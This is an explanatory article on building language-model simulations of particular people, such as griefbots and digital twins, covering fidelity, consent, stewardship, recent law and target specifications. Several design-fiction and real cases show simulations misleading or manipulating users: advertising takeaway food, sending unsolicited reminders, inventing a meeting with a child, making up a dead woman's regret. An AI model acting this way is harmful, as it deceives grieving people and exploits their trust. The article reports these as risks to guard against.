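# Simulating a particular person's values and voice with a language model

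## What it means to simulate a particular person

A simulation of a particular person is a language model set up to answer as one real person, the subject, would. The subject may be living or dead. People have built such simulations to keep talking with a dead partner, to leave stories for grandchildren, to tell a child bedtime stories while the father is at work, and to answer questions for a member of parliament. A simulation of a dead person made for mourners is usually called a griefbot, and sometimes a deadbot, deathbot or generative ghost. Companies and journalists tend to call a simulation of a living person a "digital twin" or "clone".

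Joshua Barbeau, a freelance writer in Ontario, lost his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, to liver disease in 2012, when she was 23. Eight years later, as Fagone recounts in *The Jessica Simulation* (2021), Barbeau logged on to Project December, a website where anyone could design a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Users had to supply a sample of something the bot might say and a paragraph about who was talking to whom. Barbeau picked a few of Pereira's old messages in about a minute, then spent an hour on the paragraph, which gave her dates of birth and death, her belief in astrology and numerology, and her love for him. His first conversation with the bot lasted ten hours.

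In August 2025 Mark Sewards, the Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley, put a simulation of himself online. Min (2025) calls it a "digital twin" in *A British politician turned himself into an AI chatbot*. Sewards writes in *What ‘AI Mark’ taught me about the realities of the new technology* that the idea came from the head of Neural Voice, a start-up in his constituency, who suggested that voters would benefit from a second version of their MP that never sleeps. Users speak to AI Mark and hear an immediate answer in a copy of Sewards's Yorkshire accent that PoliticsHome found very realistic. His office receives the recordings.

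Both simulations, one a private act of mourning and the other a constituency service, were built the same way. Someone takes a general language model, adds material about one person, and offers the output as what that person would say. Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, who studies the technology at the University of Cambridge, told Feltman in *AI Offers Digital Immortality for Deceased Loved Ones* that such an avatar's speech is just a prediction of how the person would react in a given moment and context. Most of the work in building or judging a simulation goes into finding out how often these predictions are wrong.

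### How a language model comes to speak as someone

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and works out how likely each possible next word is. (Strictly, the unit is the token, which is a word or a piece of one.) It gets these probabilities from training on existing text. For GPT-3, by Fagone's account, that came to half a trillion words, with Wikipedia and billions of web pages among them. To write a reply, the program draws one word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the reply is complete. If c stands for everything in the input, the probability of a reply of n words is

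P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

Anything that makes the reply sound specifically like Jessica Pereira must come from c or the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine P.

A language model chooses words partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. Jason Rohrer, the game designer who built Project December, explained this to Fagone with an unfinished sentence about a hungry person in a kitchen, which ends at "peeled myself". At temperature zero, the model always continues with an apple. At higher settings, it sometimes chooses a grapefruit. Rohrer set the temperature to 1.0, so a user who started again from the same text about the same person would get a different conversation, and perhaps what looked like a different personality. Since a single answer is only one of many the simulation could give, anyone who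 wants to know how it tends to answer a question should ask several times.

The base model is the general model before anyone adds anything about the subject. Engineers also use the term more narrowly, for a model that has been through only the first stage of training. The base model of the Jessica simulation was GPT-3. Builders have three ways to make a base model simulate a particular person.

Barbeau used a persona prompt, which is text about the subject placed in the input so that the model continues in character. Project December appended every new line from either side of the chat to this text, so Barbeau was helping to write the character he was talking to. Fagone reports that the simulation produced accurate details that Barbeau had not programmed in, and the exchange about Pereira's long walks suggests how some of this happened. Barbeau typed that she loved walking, and the reply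 repeated this. After he mentioned that she listened to the rapper DMX, the reply added Tupac, which was correct but also a fair guess about almost anyone who likes DMX.

When a person's records are too long to include whole, retrieval software can search them for passages relevant to the current question and add those to the model's input. Friends of Igor Kiriluk, a Russian computational scientist who organised Moscow's first effective altruism (EA) meetup and died in 2022, collected about 4,000 pages of his letters, papers and recordings and his mother's memories. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* (2026) puts the archive at three million tokens, but the model that drafts replies for the simulation can take in only one million. The program therefore selects relevant parts of the archive before each reply.

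Fine-tuning changes the model's weights rather than its input, by training the model further on the subject's own words or answers. An early example is the bot that the software entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda made of her friend Roman Mazurenko in 2016. Her engineers trained a network far smaller than today's models on general Russian text and then on his messages.

### Fidelity and human-likeness

A few minutes into the first conversation, Barbeau had to explain to the simulation how Pereira could be a ghost. He typed "Magic," and the reply began "I don't like magic." Pereira adored magic, and as a teenager she had filled dozens of diaries with stories about fairies, some of them in a language she invented, but a stranger would see nothing wrong with the reply. Later Barbeau asked about her childhood nicknames, which came from the way her little sisters mispronounced her name. The simulation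 made up three new ones, including "General Skankapop". Either sister would have rejected it at once, but someone who had never met Pereira might take it for a private joke.

Human-likeness is how readily anyone would take the text for a person's, while fidelity is how closely it matches the particular person being simulated. Text can have one without the other because they depend on different information. A stronger base model writes more convincing human prose on any subject. It may also make better use of the few hundred text messages a private person left, but it has no more information about that person than a weaker model does. User satisfaction is also a poor test of fidelity, because emotional fit may do more than accuracy to make a griefbot feel real, as Hulick (2026) reports in *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners*.

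A simulation can be faithful in some respects and not in others. Pereira's sister Amanda recognised the texting style and the "bubbly personality" in the transcript, although the same chat got the magic and the nicknames wrong. AI Mark had the MP's accent but few of his opinions. When PC Gamer asked for Sewards's views on AI, a technology he had just publicly urged people to embrace, it got nothing. A Washington Post reporter whose test appeared in The Nightly asked which issues mattered most to Sewards's constituents, and AI Mark replied that its knowledge base did not contain the information. Such caution keeps a simulation from misquoting the subject, but the user learns very little about him. A builder has to test answers, values and voice separately, because a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

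### From Roman Mazurenko's messages to the services of 2026

A car struck and killed Mazurenko in Moscow on 28 November 2015. Kuyda asked his friends and relatives for the messages he had sent them. According to Sisto, in *Chatting With the Dead*, she received several thousand and removed what was too personal. Her company, Luka, first used a "selective" network, which matched each incoming message to a suitable text of Mazurenko's. It later switched to a "generative" network, which recombined snippets of his texts into new sentences, according to Best Practice AI, quoting The Verge. A friend who tried the bot told The Verge's reporter that "the phrases he speaks are really his" (extract in Longreads, 2016). Luka opened the bot to the public, including people who had never known Mazurenko.

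Every later product replays a person's own words, generates new ones, or does some of each. The American journalist James Vlahos began recording his father in 2016, after his father was diagnosed with lung cancer. The twelve sessions produced 91,970 words, which Vlahos turned into a "Dadbot" using a program for scripting fictional characters' dialogue. When asked where it is, the Dadbot replies that it supposes it exists "somewhere on a computer server in San Francisco". His father could hardly have said that in the recordings, so Vlahos presumably wrote it. Fredbot, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil and his daughter Amy made from the papers of Ray's father Fred, returns only exact quotations. This keeps it from inventing statements for Fred, but an exact quotation may still be a poor answer to the question.

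*Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) bases its terms on this difference. A generative ghost always produces new content in character, can comment on events after the subject's death, and may carry out tasks such as taking part in the economy. A generative clone is the same thing for a living person, and it may become a ghost when that person dies. Under the paper's definition of a ghost, Fredbot is a griefbot but not a generative ghost.

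Project December made generation available to anyone for $5 an account when Rohrer opened it in the summer of 2020. By contrast, a tester of HereAfter AI, the company Vlahos founded, reports in Freethink's *Chatting with my own HereAfter* that his avatar could say only what he had already recorded. StoryFile became known for a similar approach using video, in which the subject answers questions on camera and the software plays the clip that best fits the viewer's question. Eternos aims to generate new speech. In NewsNation's *Post-death chat AI founder says app is a way to stay alive*, its founder, Robert LoCascio, quoted a one-time price of $10,000 to $15,000 and promised that the avatar can keep gaining knowledge after the client's death.

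The mid-2026 magazine feature *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* lists HereAfter AI, StoryFile and Eternos as available services and follows customers of two others. Jason Gowin, a Pennsylvania comedian who had been through cancer, used You, Only Virtual to make a "Robo-Dad" of himself. Gowin is still alive, and his ten-year-old son talks to the Robo-Dad a few times a week. A lab technician called Anthony paid $30 to recreate his cousin on Botify, an AI companion platform not designed for grief.

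| Service | What it collects | Where the replies come from | Latest report of it on offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project December | A sample message and a description | Newly generated text | 2024 |
| HereAfter AI | Recorded interviews and photos | The subject's own recordings | Mid-2026 |
| StoryFile | Filmed answers to questions | The subject's own recordings | Mid-2026 |
| Eternos | The client's own stories and voice | Newly generated speech | Mid-2026 |
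| You, Only Virtual | Messages, voice notes, questionnaires | Newly generated text and speech | Mid-2026 |
| Botify | The user's description, memories and images | Newly generated text, speech and pictures | Mid-2026 |

The business is still small. You, Only Virtual, one of the better-known firms, has only thousands of users, according to its founder. In April 2026, HereAfter AI was selling plans from $3.99 in Apple's App Store, where eight customers had given it an average rating of 1.5 stars. People with some technical skill can now build a simulation without one of these companies. The builder of the Kiriluk simulation pays $100 a month for the coding agent Claude Code, plus $10 to $20 for pictures, and makes repairs by hand every day.

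### Three difficulties

Anyone who builds or commissions one of these systems will face three problems. The subject's true answer is often unknown, the simulation changes over time, and the subject may never have agreed to be simulated.

If AI Mark gives a doubtful answer, a constituent can write to Sewards and ask. For a dead subject, the records settle some questions, such as whether Pereira liked magic, but leave most of them open. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes a participant in a study at Fudan University in Shanghai who showed a photograph to a simulation of her grandmother. The reply described a windy day and a scarf that the granddaughter had refused to wear. She could not tell whether she had forgotten the episode or the program had invented it, and she had nobody left to ask. A question about something that happened after the subject's death has no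 real answer to check against.

A simulation that passes a test today may fail it next month. Kiriluk's builder tried Claude Opus for planning and editing the replies, a job Claude Sonnet now does, and the project's notes record that Opus "killed Igor's voice", even though the archive had not changed. AI Mark made such odd remarks to PoliticsHome on its launch day that Sewards promised to tighten it, and he apparently limited it to a set list of local and national issues. Robo-Dad changes because a child uses it. Gowin believes that the weekly chats bring it closer to who he really is, but they could just as easily bring it closer to what his son enjoys hearing, and more chats won't show which is happening.

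Sewards and Gowin chose to be simulated. HereAfter AI's standard service nearly guarantees consent, because people have to record their own memories in the app, according to *How does HereAfter work?*. Pereira died years before GPT-3 existed, so nobody could have asked her. Barbeau told her family about the simulation only when a newspaper wanted to interview him, and the permission he then asked for was to talk to the reporter. Kiriluk's builder had the agreement of Kiriluk's mother, who holds his digital rights, and also what the builder calls "counterfactual permission", a guess that Kiriluk would have said yes. That guess is itself a prediction of what Kiriluk would say, and he can't correct it. The records can also belong to more than one person. Nowaczyk-Basińska asks whether she would have the right to give a company her private correspondence with her mother, half of which her mother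 wrote.

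## Getting permission and settling who controls the simulation

The subject, the people who wrote back, and the eventual users, who may not appear in the messages at all, each have a stake in a simulation built from someone's messages. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, call the subject the data donor, whoever holds the messages after the donor's death the data recipient, and the intended user the service interactant. Barbeau was both recipient and interactant. The scheme has no separate category for a friend whose letters are in the archive but who neither hands them over nor uses the simulation, even though that friend may lose a good deal of privacy.

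The steward is the person or body with authority to correct, restrict, update or end the simulation, and is responsible for carrying out what people have agreed to. Barbeau was in effect the steward of the Jessica simulation, although the website's owner or OpenAI, which supplied the model, could have shut it down without asking him.

### What the subject agrees to

Agreeing to "an AI version of me" leaves most of the terms unsettled. The permission has to cover which records the simulation uses, what it is for, who may talk to it, how long it runs, and whether it may give opinions the subject never expressed.

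Permission to read someone's private writing does not include permission to imitate them. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) gives the example of a woman who may be happy for her family to read her diary after her death but not want software to use it to compose new statements in her name.

The simulation's purpose needs the same care. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska invented three companies and wrote a story about the customers of each, a method called design fiction. The stories can't show how often such products go wrong, but all three products are technically possible now. In one story, a woman named Bianca uploads the messages of her dead grandmother, Laura, to an app called MaNana. The free version reproduces Laura's dialect and her usual typing errors. One evening, while Bianca is making carbonara from Laura's recipe, the bot suggests that she order it from a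 delivery service. Bianca may have been right that Laura would have liked to keep her company, but that doesn't mean Laura would have agreed to advertise takeaway food.

The Kurzweils limited Fredbot's audience to the immediate family. Morris and Brubaker note that the public Mazurenko bot drew mixed reactions from his friends and family. Even a living subject's permission should cover how long the simulation lasts, including what happens to it at death. Morris and Brubaker expect many ghosts to begin as clones that handle minor emails. Unless the owner decides otherwise, such an assistant becomes a memorial when the owner dies.

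The hardest permission to settle is whether the simulation may express new opinions. Every reply from a generative simulation attributes new sentences to the subject, so a subject who forbids all new statements is in effect asking for a Fredbot, which only quotes what the person wrote. Published proposals conflict on this. Morris and Brubaker's ghost may comment on later events, whereas Spitale and Germani would forbid new memories and any development beyond the limits the subject set. Many subjects will probably want something in between, such as allowing guesses about their opinions on books but not on elections. A builder will learn more about what the subject would allow by showing them twenty sample answers, some of them wrong, than by explaining the word "generative".

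After the singer Qiao Renliang died, fans made an AI avatar of him without his consent or his parents'. According to Spitale and Germani, the parents were outraged and said that the video "exposed scars". Whether the fans also wronged Qiao himself depends on what interests the dead have, which is disputed, but they distressed his parents either way.

Companies that supply language models sometimes set their own rules for simulating people. In 2021 OpenAI reportedly cut off Project December's access to GPT-3 for breaking its safety guidelines, but the project later returned with its own technology. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska report that by 2023, OpenAI's policy required anyone simulating a real person, other than a historical public figure, to either get explicit consent or label the result as simulated or a parody. A label keeps users from being misled, but it doesn't protect someone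 who would have refused to be simulated.

### The people who wrote to the subject

Copyright law partly answers Nowaczyk-Basińska's question about her correspondence with her mother. The writer of a letter generally keeps the copyright in it, even when someone else has the paper, and the writer's heirs inherit that right. A daughter with both sides of a correspondence therefore owns the copyright in her own letters and may have inherited a share of the copyright in her mother's. If the same box holds letters from an uncle, he still owns the copyright in those. Lawyers dispute whether feeding such letters to a language model infringes copyright. The uncle will probably care more about privacy, since his nieces could ask the simulation about a debt he mentioned only to his sister.

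Before agreeing, he would need to know whether his letters will go to a company or stay on a relative's computer. He would also need to know whether the simulation will use them only to make sense of his sister's replies or may repeat what he told her, and to whom. Spitale and Germani want affirmative permission from everyone implicated. Asking everyone is feasible for a few dozen letters, but hardly anyone with an ordinary email account could get all those permissions, let alone the builder working from Kiriluk's 4,000 pages.

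A builder who doesn't have the correspondents' permission can leave out their messages. The simulation loses some fidelity, because a reply like "Yes, but not on Sunday" means little without the question. Leaving them out also doesn't fully protect the correspondents, since the subject's own messages contain a lot of information about other people. The builder can also cut the most personal passages, as Kuyda did, or let the simulation draw on a conversation only when it is talking to someone who took part in it. Researchers who test voice on real message histories, as in the Personal Imitation Game, face the same problem with other people's messages.

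Whether a correspondent can withdraw permission depends on how the builder uses the letters. If the model retrieves letters from an archive, the builder can delete that correspondent's, and later replies will no longer draw on them. If the model was fine-tuned on the letters, they have already changed its weights, and the dependable remedy is to go back to an earlier version and train it again without them. Anyone who promises correspondents a right to withdraw should therefore keep their words out of the training data.

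### The people who will talk to it

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose a principle of mutual consent, under which the subject must agree to the simulation and users must agree before a company introduces them to it. They illustrate the need for this with a story about a company called Stay. Henry, who is 67 and in palliative care, secretly makes a simulation of himself and names his adult children, Rebecca and Simon, as its users. A few days after the funeral, both receive an email inviting them to talk to it. Simon ignores the link and gets a stream of reminders, some written by the bot. Rebecca finds the conversations comforting, then exhausting, and feels guilty about stopping because her father wanted her to use the simulation. In an interview for Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital ‘ghosts’ of the dead?*, Nowaczyk-Basińska stressed the word "secretly".

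Henry could have asked his children, but a dying father's request is hard to refuse. It would be better for a steward to ask them some weeks after the funeral, in a letter that the simulation did not write. The letter should state who can read the conversations, and that either child can stop using the simulation without ending it for the other. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would also keep simulations of private individuals who have died off social media and ban notifications outside the service. Spitale and Germani give the example of a survivor of domestic abuse who comes across a simulation of the abuser.

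Some people use a simulation without knowing it, so they can't agree to talk to it. Morris and Brubaker describe a busy professional whose clone answers email so well that her correspondents believe she wrote the replies.

Children can't give this consent themselves, and their parents' agreement may not be enough. In the story about Paren't, a dying woman named Anna trains a simulation of herself for her eight-year-old son, Sam, with his father's approval. She also adjusts its answers. After her death, the simulation corrects Sam when he speaks of her in the past tense, and later it describes an upcoming in-person meeting with him. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want such services restricted to adults. They acknowledge that little research exists on grieving children and AI, and put the burden of proof on the companies.

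CBA National's *The right to stay dead*, an opinion piece against griefbots, adds that children come to understand that death is permanent between the ages of five and seven, and that a machine answering in a parent's voice works against that understanding. The argument applies best to children younger than Sam, who is already past that age. The case for an adults-only rule is also weaker for a collection of a grandmother's recorded stories than for a program that can invent an appointment with her.

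### When the dead left no instructions

Pereira, like most people who have died, left no instructions about being simulated. There are three main views on what others may do without them.

The strictest view is that nobody should simulate a person who did not agree to it while alive. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska attribute a version of it to the philosophers Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi, who compare a person's data to a corpse. Museums owe human remains respect and may not treat them merely as a source of income, and Öhman and Floridi think digital remains deserve the same treatment. They would ban services from recreating users' friends and relatives. The best argument for this view is that a simulation, unlike a photograph album, makes a dead person say things, and the only person entitled to object is no longer able to.

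Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska reply that a ban isn't feasible, partly because a company would have trouble verifying a dead person's consent. This is a good objection to a law, but it is weak against a rule that a family adopts for itself. It also doesn't apply to services like HereAfter AI, where the subject has to make the recordings. A better objection is that the strict view treats everyone who died before the question arose as having refused, including people who would have been delighted.

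On the second view, relatives may decide. Somebody has to settle a dead person's affairs, and close relatives, who already arrange the funeral and inherit the letters, usually know the most about her and have lost the most. Spitale and Germani describe how the parents of Joaquin Oliver, who died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, recreated their son, at first to hear his voice again in private. Their claim is about as strong as anyone's could be, and few people would deny them that private use. But in 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed the recreation in public as part of the parents' campaign for gun control. The interview attributed political speech to their son, and their authority to do that is much less clear, however likely he would have been to agree with it. Inheriting a person's letters doesn't by itself give relatives the right to write new ones in her name.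 Relatives also have interests of their own, including money, and they quarrel.

The third view is that the dead have no interests, so nobody can harm them. Epicurus classically argued that harm needs someone to suffer it, and the dead no longer exist. On this view, the avatar could hurt only Qiao's parents. The philosopher George Pitcher answered in 1984 that the victim is the person as she was while alive. She wanted her secrets kept, and a later betrayal defeats that wish even though she never finds out. Legal practice seems to fit Pitcher's view better. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *From mourning to machine* points to wills, and to a Canadian privacy law that stops organisations from disclosing personal information without consent for 20 years after a death.

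A follower of Epicurus can explain these rules differently. People worry less while alive if they know that others will carry out their wishes after they die, so everyone gains from honouring wills. By the same reasoning, people should honour instructions about simulations. But this argument gives little protection to someone like Pereira, who left no instructions.

Spitale and Germani offer the most detailed version of the strict view. They accept a digital ghost only if the subject made an informed decision to have one, much like an advance directive for medical care. It must use only data that people gave for the purpose, make its artificial nature unmistakable, serve remembrance or grief support rather than commerce or politics, and stay private. It must also preserve rather than invent. The heirs or estate can revise, pause or retire it, while the company is only a custodian. The simulations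 of Pereira and Kiriluk fail the first condition, the subject's informed decision. So does Fredbot, although it never invents a word, which suggests that the conditions group together risks of very different sizes.

Relatives can reasonably approve a search tool that quotes a dead woman's letters to her children, because it does little that the children couldn't do with the letters themselves. If the tool writes new sentences in her name, there should be some evidence of her own attitude to being simulated. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska suggest that services ask users during the build whether they ever discussed with her how she wanted people to remember her. A public simulation of a private person should require that person's own prior agreement, because its errors reach people who can't recognise them.

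### What the law reaches in late 2026

The main American likeness laws would not have stopped Barbeau from typing to a simulation of Pereira, because they protect voices, faces and names that can earn money.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8391* (2025) rewrote the state's rules on digital replicas of the dead. The changes took effect when the governor signed them on 11 December 2025, according to the law firm Mitchell Silberberg & Knupp. The law now defines a digital replica as a highly realistic computer-made representation that is readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness. The replica rule protects only performers who lived in New York when they died. A separate rule forbids unauthorised use of a dead person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in goods or advertising, if these had commercial value at the person's death or because of it. A company that sold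 text chats with a dead novelist under her name might break this second rule, though it could try to rely on the exemption for literary works. Under the old text, a conspicuous disclaimer could protect someone who used an unauthorised replica in a scripted film, but the amendment removed that defence.

The California Legislature's *AB 1836* (2024) sets damages of at least $10,000 for an unauthorised replica of a dead person's voice or likeness in an audiovisual work or sound recording. The voice or likeness must have commercial value, and the protection lasts 70 years. If the person left no instructions about these rights, holders of more than half of them must agree to any use. A surviving spouse gets half and the children split the other half equally. With two children, the spouse therefore needs the agreement of at least one child, and the children cannot authorise a use without the spouse.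 If there are two children and no spouse, each child holds half, so both must agree.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act has been in force since July 2024 and protects people even after death, according to AGORA's *ELVIS Act (Tennessee)*. Dickinson Wright notes in *Suspicious Minds* that the act defines a voice as a sound, which leaves out text. A person is liable for knowingly making an unauthorised voice or likeness available to the public (Holland & Knight, 2024). The act also applies to anyone who distributes a tool whose main purpose is to produce one. A widow who plays a clone of her husband's voice at home is probably not liable, but the company that sold her the cloning tool might be.

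The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), which the Judiciary Committee reported to the full Senate on 24 June 2026, would create federal rights in voice and visual likeness. It would also override future state laws on digital replicas, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*. The bill has no legal force until it is enacted. MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* (2026) reports that several states are considering protection for up to 100 years after death. A longer term would help estates that have something to license, but it would not help people such as a retired bus driver whose son builds a chatbot.

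A different group of laws may apply to a text griefbot that a company offers to the public. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with laws on chatbots that hold continuing conversations with users. New York's, California's and Hawaii's are already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Common requirements include telling users that they are talking to AI, protecting minors and having a procedure for users in crisis. New York added further restrictions in October 2026 to protect children (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). These laws protect users and don't require permission from the person being simulated.

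The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not cover dead people's data (recital 27), although member states may make their own rules. It still protects living people, so if a company processes a dead woman's letters, the regulation applies to details about others, such as a living uncle's debt. A relative who works on the letters at home can usually rely on the exemption for purely personal or household activity.

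Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to prohibit people from publicly sharing realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without consent, with protection lasting 50 years after death. In China, Article 49 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets relatives view, copy, correct and delete a dead person's data for their own legitimate interests, unless that person arranged otherwise. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that would have barred companies from simulating elderly users' relatives. Anyone building a simulation in Denmark or China would need to check the current status of these proposals.

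| Rule | What it covers | Does it reach a private, text-only griefbot? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York, as amended in 2025 | Voice and visual replicas of dead performers; commercial use of names and likenesses | No |
| California, AB 1836 | Voice and visual replicas in films and recordings; commercial use of names and likenesses | No |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Voices and likenesses made public, and tools for producing them | No |
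| NO FAKES bill | Voice and visual likeness | No, even if Congress passes it |
| State companion-chatbot laws | Companies' duties to users | Possibly, if a company provides it |
| EU, GDPR | Data about living people | Only for living people's data, and usually not for a relative working at home |
| Denmark, 2025 proposal | Realistic imitations of appearance or voice, shared publicly | No |
| China, Article 49 | Relatives' rights over a dead person's data | Yes, through the records |

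ElderLawAnswers' *AI and the Digital Afterlife* (2026) similarly concludes that American likeness laws do little to stop a relative from recreating someone noncommercially for comfort. In most places, then, the only limits on a private text simulation will be those that the subject, the family and the service agree on.

### Ending a simulation

When Rebecca asks Stay to deactivate the simulation of her father, Henry, the company refuses because he prepaid for twenty years and stopping early would breach its contract with him. Only Henry could have released the company from the contract, and he is dead. MaNana lets Bianca delete her account but not the simulation of Laura.

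A service needs separate procedures for leaving a simulation and for ending it. Simon should be able to leave while Rebecca keeps using it. Someone with authority has to decide to end it for everyone, and Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would let the person who supplied the data request this. They also suggest retiring a simulation automatically after a period without use, as Google does with accounts inactive for at least two years. Some families may want a small ceremony to mark the end.

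A builder should settle in advance what ending the simulation involves, because switching off the chat leaves the archive, any fine-tuned model and the saved conversations on someone's computer. The family may want to keep the letters and delete everything else.

### A one-page authority record

Irene Novak, a fictional example, is a 74-year-old widow and retired surveyor with two adult children, Petra and Daniel, and a nine-year-old granddaughter, Lia. She chooses Owen Price, a former colleague, as steward because he has no share in her estate and both children can tolerate him. Her record is one page long.

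| Matter | Irene's instruction |
| --- | --- |
| Creating it | Owen may have it built after my death, once he has told both children. Text only. |
| Records | My letters, my diaries and the interviews I recorded this year. Other people's letters only with their written agreement, and never for fine-tuning. |
| Purpose | Family stories and company. It may guess what I would think of a book if it labels the guess. It may not discuss my will, my children's marriages or elections, or speak for me in a court or hospital. |
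| Reading the records | Petra, Daniel and Owen. The 1998 diary is for Owen only, and stays out of the simulation. |
| Talking to it | Petra and Daniel, if they wish. Lia when she is 18; until then she may hear my recordings. |
| Correcting it | Either child may report an error. Owen checks the records, makes the change and keeps a dated log. |
| Changing the model | Owen approves it after comparing old and new answers, because a new model may not sound like me. |
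| Pausing it | Either child, at once, for up to 30 days, once a year. |
| Ending it | At once if both children ask. If one asks, Owen decides within 30 days. In any case after two years without use, or ten years after my death. |
| Disagreements | Any wider use needs both children. Owen decides everything else and gives written reasons. |
| Replacing Owen | My niece Clara. If she can't do it either, the simulation ends. |

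Two years after Irene's death, Petra talks to the simulation every Sunday. One week it tells her that Irene always regretted selling the lake cottage, a sale that Daniel had pressed for. Daniel pauses the simulation that evening and asks Owen to end it. Owen searches the letters and diaries and finds one entry that describes the sale as a relief and none that express regret. He shows both children the entry, logs the error and adds the cottage to the forbidden subjects.

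Daniel still wants the simulation gone, because he can't bear a machine making up his mother's feelings. Petra wants to keep it and add Irene's voice. Adding the voice would be a wider use, so Daniel's refusal is enough to block it. Owen decides whether to end the simulation. He might let Petra continue but remove Daniel's own letters and stop the simulation from discussing Daniel. A different steward might consider one invented regret reason enough to end it, which the record would also allow. Owen must decide within the 30 days.

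California's default rule, which would have left Petra and Daniel with half each and nobody to break a tie, wouldn't have applied, because Irene's likeness has no commercial value and her simulation has no voice or face. For the same reason, a court might not enforce every line of her record. She can strengthen Owen's position by leaving him the copyright in her letters and diaries in her will, along with money for the monthly fees. She should also have the company make the record part of its contract, so that it can't refuse Owen the way Stay refused Rebecca.

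## Choosing which version of the person to model

Irene Novak's one-page record specifies which papers Owen may use and which subjects the simulation must avoid, but not which version of her he should build. She was a working surveyor at 40 and a widow at 74, and she probably wrote to Petra in ways she never wrote to Daniel. Owen could use the same boxes to build several simulations that are each faithful to something she wrote but give conflicting answers. Before he can mark any answer wrong, he needs a target specification, a short written statement of the date at which the simulation's knowledge stops, the audience it speaks to, and whether it copies what Irene did or what she would have endorsed on reflection.

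### Date, audience and standard

The cutoff date is the last day whose events the simulation may draw on. The day of death is often a poor choice, because many people spend their last months ill. For some purposes, no date works. In 2025 the family of Christopher Pelkey, who died in a road-rage shooting, showed an Arizona court an AI video of him forgiving the man who shot him. Spitale and Germani object that dying might have changed his outlook, and that no data about him could include that experience.

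A cutoff date keeps later letters out of the archive, but the base model's training text still covers the years that followed. Builders can tell the model in the prompt to ignore anything after the cutoff. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on three models in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*. It worked about 82.5% of the time for facts they asked about directly, such as who was president, but only about 19.2% of the time when a later event had affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told that it is 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because nobody yet knew that a pandemic would delay them by a year.

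Models that reason before answering did better on these indirect questions, and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) raised GPT-4o's score on a filtered set of them from 50.5% to 66.4% by having it restate the cutoff in one sentence and then recall relevant facts with their dates. Today's models may do better, but leaks of this kind are hard to spot. *TimeChara* (2024), a test for simulations of fictional characters, checks whether a first-year Harry Potter can name his wife, an error everyone would notice. But a simulation of a man who died in 2018 could never mention the pandemic and still advise his son against opening a restaurant in 2019 because of it.

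The audience matters because people present themselves differently to different people. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a simulation of their lead author from 434,085 messages between him and 2,949 other people, sent from 2013 to 2024. The archive includes chats with friends, family, coworkers and people he met on dating apps. Retrieval searched the whole archive for every reply, so something he wrote to a date could shape an answer to a colleague. A builder who wants to simulate how he talks to colleagues should favour the work chats, which leaves much less material to draw on.

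A model that copies what the subject did will differ from one that copies what he would have endorsed whenever he fell short of his own standards. If he shouted at his children and later apologised, for example, only the first model would shout. Evidence of what he would have endorsed is scarce, consisting mainly of apologies, second thoughts and advice to others, and the builder is likely to fill the gaps with their own idea of a better man. His later opinions aren't automatically more considered either, since illness, money trouble or a quarrel can change someone's mind. The safer default is to copy what he said and did, except where he explicitly expressed second thoughts.

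Sometimes the purpose of a simulation requires leaving out part of the person. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) gives the example of omitting an abusive parent's hostile language to help a patient forgive. That may be good therapy, but unless the parent came to reject that language, the simulation is no longer faithful to him. The builder should record the omission in the specification.

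### Morris and Brubaker's design choices

Morris and Brubaker describe seven dimensions along which generative ghosts vary. Five of them affect how faithfully a ghost represents someone's views. The other two, whether the ghost has a body and whether it represents a person or a pet, have little effect.

Provenance means who made or authorised the simulation, and the deployment timeline means whether it went into use before or after the subject's death. Someone who builds her own simulation can choose which version of herself it models and correct it while she is alive. Her corrections may make it kinder or wiser than she was, but her family will compare it with the woman they knew. If someone else builds it after her death, the builder has to justify the choice of version from the records.

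A simulation can speak as the subject, which Morris and Brubaker call reincarnation, or about the subject, which they call representation. Some users find the first person unsettling. The third person has a clear advantage for fidelity, because when Irene never wrote about a topic, the simulation can say so instead of inventing a sentence for her.

One person can have several simulations. A man who discussed his religious beliefs with his wife but never at work might want one version for her and another for his colleagues. The drawback is that users compare their versions. A son who learns that his sister's version of their mother is warmer than his will want to know which is right, even though both may be. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) let living people talk to a separate simulated future self for each of two options in a major decision,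 plus one for an option they hadn't listed. None of those selves exists yet, so it makes little sense to ask which is accurate.

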